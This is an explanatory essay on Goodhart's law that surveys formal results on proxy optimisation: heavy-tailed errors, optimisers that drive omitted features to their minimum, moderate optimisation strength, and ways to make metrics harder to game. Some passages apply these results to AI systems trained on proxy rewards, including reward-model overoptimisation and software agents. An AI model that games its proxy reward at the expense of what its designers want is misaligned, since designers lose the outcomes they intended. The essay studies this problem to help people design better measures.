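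El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, proxy and target had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the best proxy score scored 986 on the target, while the best available version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real recommendation systems.

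### No, benign, weak and strong outcomes

A falling correlation doesn't show whether the target itself is falling. With normal errors, the correlation among those chosen approaches zero while their average target keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, therefore define four outcomes mainly by what happens to the average target as selection tightens:

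| Outcome | Average target of those chosen | Correlation among those chosen | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Approaches its maximum | Stays positive | The target's tail is heavier than the error's |
| Benign | Approaches its maximum | Approaches zero | Normal target, normal errors |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of the maximum | Not part of the definition | Target between 0 and 1, exponential errors |
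| Strong | Approaches its minimum | Not part of the definition | Heavy-tailed errors that are largest where the target is lowest |

For a normal target, which has no maximum, the second column means the average rises without limit. The 2024 paper used some of the same terms differently, calling an outcome "strong" if the correlation among those chosen was negative. A target between 0 and 1 with independent power-law errors is strong in that sense but only weak in the newer one, because its average falls to that of a random choice but no lower.

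The newer paper also drops the assumption that errors are independent of the target. If target and error are jointly normal and the target varies more than the error, the outcome remains benign whatever their correlation. In this case, the tails of the distributions therefore matter more than the dependence between target and error.

In an example with heavy-tailed errors, Majka and El-Mhamdi found that selection can bring the average target close to its minimum. The target averages 1 across all candidates and can't fall below 0, and candidates with lower targets tend to have larger errors. The average target of those chosen is roughly (η/cut-off)^(*b* − 1), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger *b* means a lighter tail. With η = 1 and a cut-off of 10, this average is about 0.01 if *b* is 3, and 0.001 if *b* is 4. The lighter tail lowers the average more because a candidate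 needs an even lower target to have a large error. The heaviness of the error's tail would therefore not be enough on its own to predict the harm.

### Features that the proxy omits

In these models, somebody chooses from a fixed set of candidates, but a factory manager or a computer program can also create new options, and may improve the proxy by making something else worse. *Constructing Goodhart*, an online discussion of how to model the problem, uses an old story about Soviet factories that had to produce as many nails as possible and made tiny, useless ones. The nail count is a good guide to how many machines to install, because adding machines makes more nails without changing their size, but it is a bad guide to the size of the mould, because a smaller mould makes more nails by making each one smaller.

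At first, such a factory may be able to make both more nails and better ones, for example by shrinking a mould that is far too big. But managers usually make the easy improvements early, and after that they can only make more nails by making them smaller or weaker. This still helps if the factory was making too few nails, but eventually the losses outweigh the gains.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a formal version of this idea. In its model, a principal wants more of each of several features of the world. Limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once, and each has a minimum. The optimiser receives a proxy that includes only some of the features. If it settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower an omitted feature slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the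 proxy includes, so it would not have finished.

One of their examples is a content service whose owner values advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The target is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose that none can be negative and that the service starts at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total of 16. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The service can raise both to 3.7 without reducing anything else, which brings the total to 19.5. Reducing diversity and well-being to 5 then allows revenue and engagement to rise to 5, which brings the total to its maximum of 20. But the proxy keeps rising until revenue and engagement are both 7.1 and the other two are zero, for a total of 14.1.

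Driving an omitted feature to its minimum does not always harm the target. If the target is *x* + 2*y*, the resource limit is *x* + *y* ≤ 5 and the proxy is *y*, the optimiser ends with *x* at 0 and *y* at 5, which also maximises the target.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which harm is certain. It must be impossible to sacrifice one feature indefinitely while holding the target above a fixed level. The corresponding formal property of the set of possible states is compactness. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the target below any given level, provided an omitted feature can fall far enough.

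### Neth's conditions

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. In his example, the target is *x* + *y*, perhaps happiness plus beauty, and the proxy is *x*. Neither *x* nor *y* can be negative, and resources limit them to 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. In the best state, *x* and *y* are both 3.32, and the target is 6.64. Optimising the proxy leads to *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0, where the target is 4.25.

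Whether this is harmful depends on the starting point. The table assumes that the optimiser raises *x* first and lowers *y* only when it has to:

| Start | Target at start | Highest target on the way | Target at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

The principal ends up worse off starting from (3, 3) but slightly better off starting from (2, 2), like the school whose teacher had hours to spare. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't explain the difference. The theorem shows only that optimisation would be harmful if *y* could fall far enough, and here *y* can't fall below zero. Even from (2, 2), most of the possible gain is lost at the end, when the optimiser gives up 2 units of *y* for the last quarter of a unit of *x*.

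Neth also thinks that compactness rules out too many targets, because it fails for any target with a worst possible value. Suppose the principal converts *x* + *y* into a rating between 0 and 1 that rises with the sum. The ranking of states stays the same, and optimising *x* still leads to the same bad corner, but the theorem no longer applies.

He proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance holds if every state that is best for the target has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Optimising the proxy then can't lead to the best state. The condition holds from both starting points, because the best state has *y* at 3.32. It shows that the principal falls short of the ideal, here by 2.39 units, but not whether the principal would have done better to leave things alone.

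Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. With *y* at zero, the target is at most 4.25. The condition therefore holds for a start at (3, 3), where the target is 6, and correctly predicts harm, but it fails for a start at (2, 2), where the target is 4.

Actual Balance guarantees harm, but harm can also occur without it. With a third feature, *z*, the target becomes *x* + *y* + *z* and the limit becomes 2^*x* + 2^*y* + 2^*z* ≤ 20. Optimising *x* from (2, 2, 2) lowers the target from 6 to 4.17, but Actual Balance fails because the target can reach 6.50 with only *y* or only *z* at zero. Harm is guaranteed whenever the start is better than every state with all the omitted features at their minimum. This weaker condition holds here, because the target is at most 4.17 in those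 states.

Neth finds it plausible that the real world usually satisfies Actual Balance, because the things people can't measure often matter a great deal. But checking the condition requires knowing how good the present state is and how good the alternatives could be, which a principal who relies on a proxy may not know. The theorems also describe only where optimisation ends, not how soon the target begins to fall.

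Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as optimisation proceeds, so that it always includes the features to which the target is currently most and least sensitive. Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature at some point, as well as the target's sensitivity to each. He prefers to stop optimising as soon as the target starts to fall and then look for a better proxy, which requires knowing only whether the target is getting better or worse. Even that can be hard to judge if the harm appears late or something else is affecting the target at the same time.

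### Limited capability

An optimiser that can't reach the extremes may do some good with a poor proxy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a version of this claim, which they call Goldilocks' Law, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider an AI system that receives only limited information about what its designer wants. The system starts with the best behaviour it could choose without knowing anything about its environment or the designer's wishes. The designer then trains it on a proxy and penalises departures from that behaviour. However little information the proxy can contain, some combination of proxy and optimisation strength gives a better result on average than the starting behaviour. The theorem requires only that some of the equally promising starting behaviours sometimes turn out better than others.

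A simple example shows why moderate optimisation can help. Suppose a program starts by choosing at random among 1,000 plans:

| Number of plans | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 499 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −10 |

Before optimisation, the average target is 0.49. Optimisation multiplies each plan's probability by e^(λ × proxy) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where a higher λ means stronger optimisation. At λ = 1 the average target rises to 0.62, because the program picks good plans more often and the terrible one is still rare. At λ = 2 the average is −0.08, and at λ = 4 it is −8.4, because the program now picks the terrible plan most of the time. Researchers have measured the same kind of rise and fall with reward models.

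Goldilocks' Law guarantees only that a suitable proxy and strength exist. It doesn't provide a way to find them or show how large the gain is, and it doesn't imply that every imperfect proxy will work. In the example, a designer who couldn't observe the target couldn't know that λ = 1 is a good choice and λ = 2 is not.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a very capable system needs a great deal of information to be safe. Such a system may be able to bring about only a tiny fraction of conceivable outcomes, and the designer can't know in advance which ones, so the proxy has to rank safe outcomes above dangerous ones almost everywhere. The minimum information needed is inversely proportional to the chance that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome. For a system that manages software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy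 might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

Those figures are rough guesses. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but both people and reward models generalise from one outcome to others. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with the same value, but still assume that the groups are unrelated. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation for future work.

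### What the results imply for design

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) discusses several ways to make a proxy harder to game. Diversification, which means measuring more things, follows most directly from the theorems about omitted features. If a school's rating depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, science and art don't affect it. Manheim argues that even crude measures of them can help a lot. Neth's example supports this. If the proxy is *x* plus only a tenth of *y*, optimisation from any starting point ends with a target value of 5.05 instead of 4.25. With half of *y*, it ends at 6.47, close to the maximum of 6.64.

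Using several measures also helps against rare large errors, if the measures go wrong independently. In the example with a million candidates, a principal could have everyone scored twice and use the lower score. About one candidate would then benefit from the error, instead of 1,000, because both scores would have to be wrong. But extra measures don't help if people can exploit all of them in the same way, as when pupils cheat on every test. More measures also make it harder for people to know what to concentrate on.

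A principal who cannot afford to measure everything can compensate by randomising. Suppose the principal in Neth's example can measure *x* or *y*, but not both, and announces that a coin toss after the work is finished will decide which one to reward. The optimiser's expected reward is half of *x* plus half of *y*, so the best strategy is to maximise the target. If the principal instead tosses the coin and announces the result before the work begins, the optimiser will neglect the quantity that lost. However, Manheim warns that people may find it unfair for their reward to depend on chance, and that uncertainty may discourage them from trying.

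With specification after the fact, the principal sets some details of the measure, such as the weight of each part, once the results are in. People can't aim at weights that don't exist yet, and the principal can discard a measure that someone has obviously gamed. But this delays rewards, and whoever sets the weights could use them to favour friends. Manheim recommends leaving only part of the measure open and giving the decision to someone without a stake in it. Committing in advance to setting the open details by random draw removes that person's discretion.

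Secrecy works best when people understand the goal but not the measure, since their safest strategy is then to pursue the goal. If they understand neither, the rewards seem arbitrary and don't motivate anyone. Secrets also leak, and people can learn a lot about the measure from seeing who gets rewarded. Manheim therefore thinks secrecy suits measures that the principal uses once and then replaces. Secrecy doesn't prevent the recording mistakes, which occur even if nobody knows how the score works.

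The results on limited capability support another of his suggestions, which is to reward people for reaching a standard instead of for the highest possible score. However, people can start to treat a limit as a goal. Manheim cites the maximum working hours for flight crews, which airlines came to treat as the amount their crews should work. A principal can also set a minimum for what the proxy omits. If *y* can't fall below 2 in Neth's example, the target's value is 6 after *x* is optimised. But somebody then has to measure *y* well enough to enforce the minimum.

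When rewarding any available measure would make things worse, Manheim suggests dropping the reward and using the measures only to find problems. For example, a manager could use sales figures to pair struggling employees with successful ones, but not to set bonuses. Employees then have much less reason to game the figures, as long as nobody later turns them into targets.

### Assumptions that real cases break

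The theorems about tails assume that the distributions stay fixed while selection becomes stricter. In most of the policy cases, people changed their behaviour because of the reward, so the errors changed too. Some organisations also gamed much more than others, as American insurers did with diagnosis codes. A principal who measured the error's tail before introducing a reward could therefore get the wrong answer.

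The assumption that the error is independent of the target is just as doubtful. Gaming by poorer families in Georgia may have corrected some errors, whereas gaming by weak drivers made the driving test less accurate. Dependence can therefore make a proxy better or worse, and telling which requires evidence about who games it.

The models of omitted features assume that the optimiser always gains from a higher proxy, which is not true when the reward depends only on reaching a threshold. An ambulance service with a target of reaching 75 per cent of urgent calls in time stood to gain from neglecting other patients only while it was below that level.

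The theorems also assume that a single optimiser controls every feature and keeps going until it can't raise the proxy any more. A head teacher who wants higher maths scores is constrained by timetables, and by parents and teachers who care about other subjects, which can stop science from falling to its minimum. Software agents may face fewer constraints, and a developer can run millions of training attempts, so they come closer to meeting these assumptions. Even so, developers may stop training before the proxy reaches its maximum, and they change the tests, whereas the theorems assume a fixed proxy.
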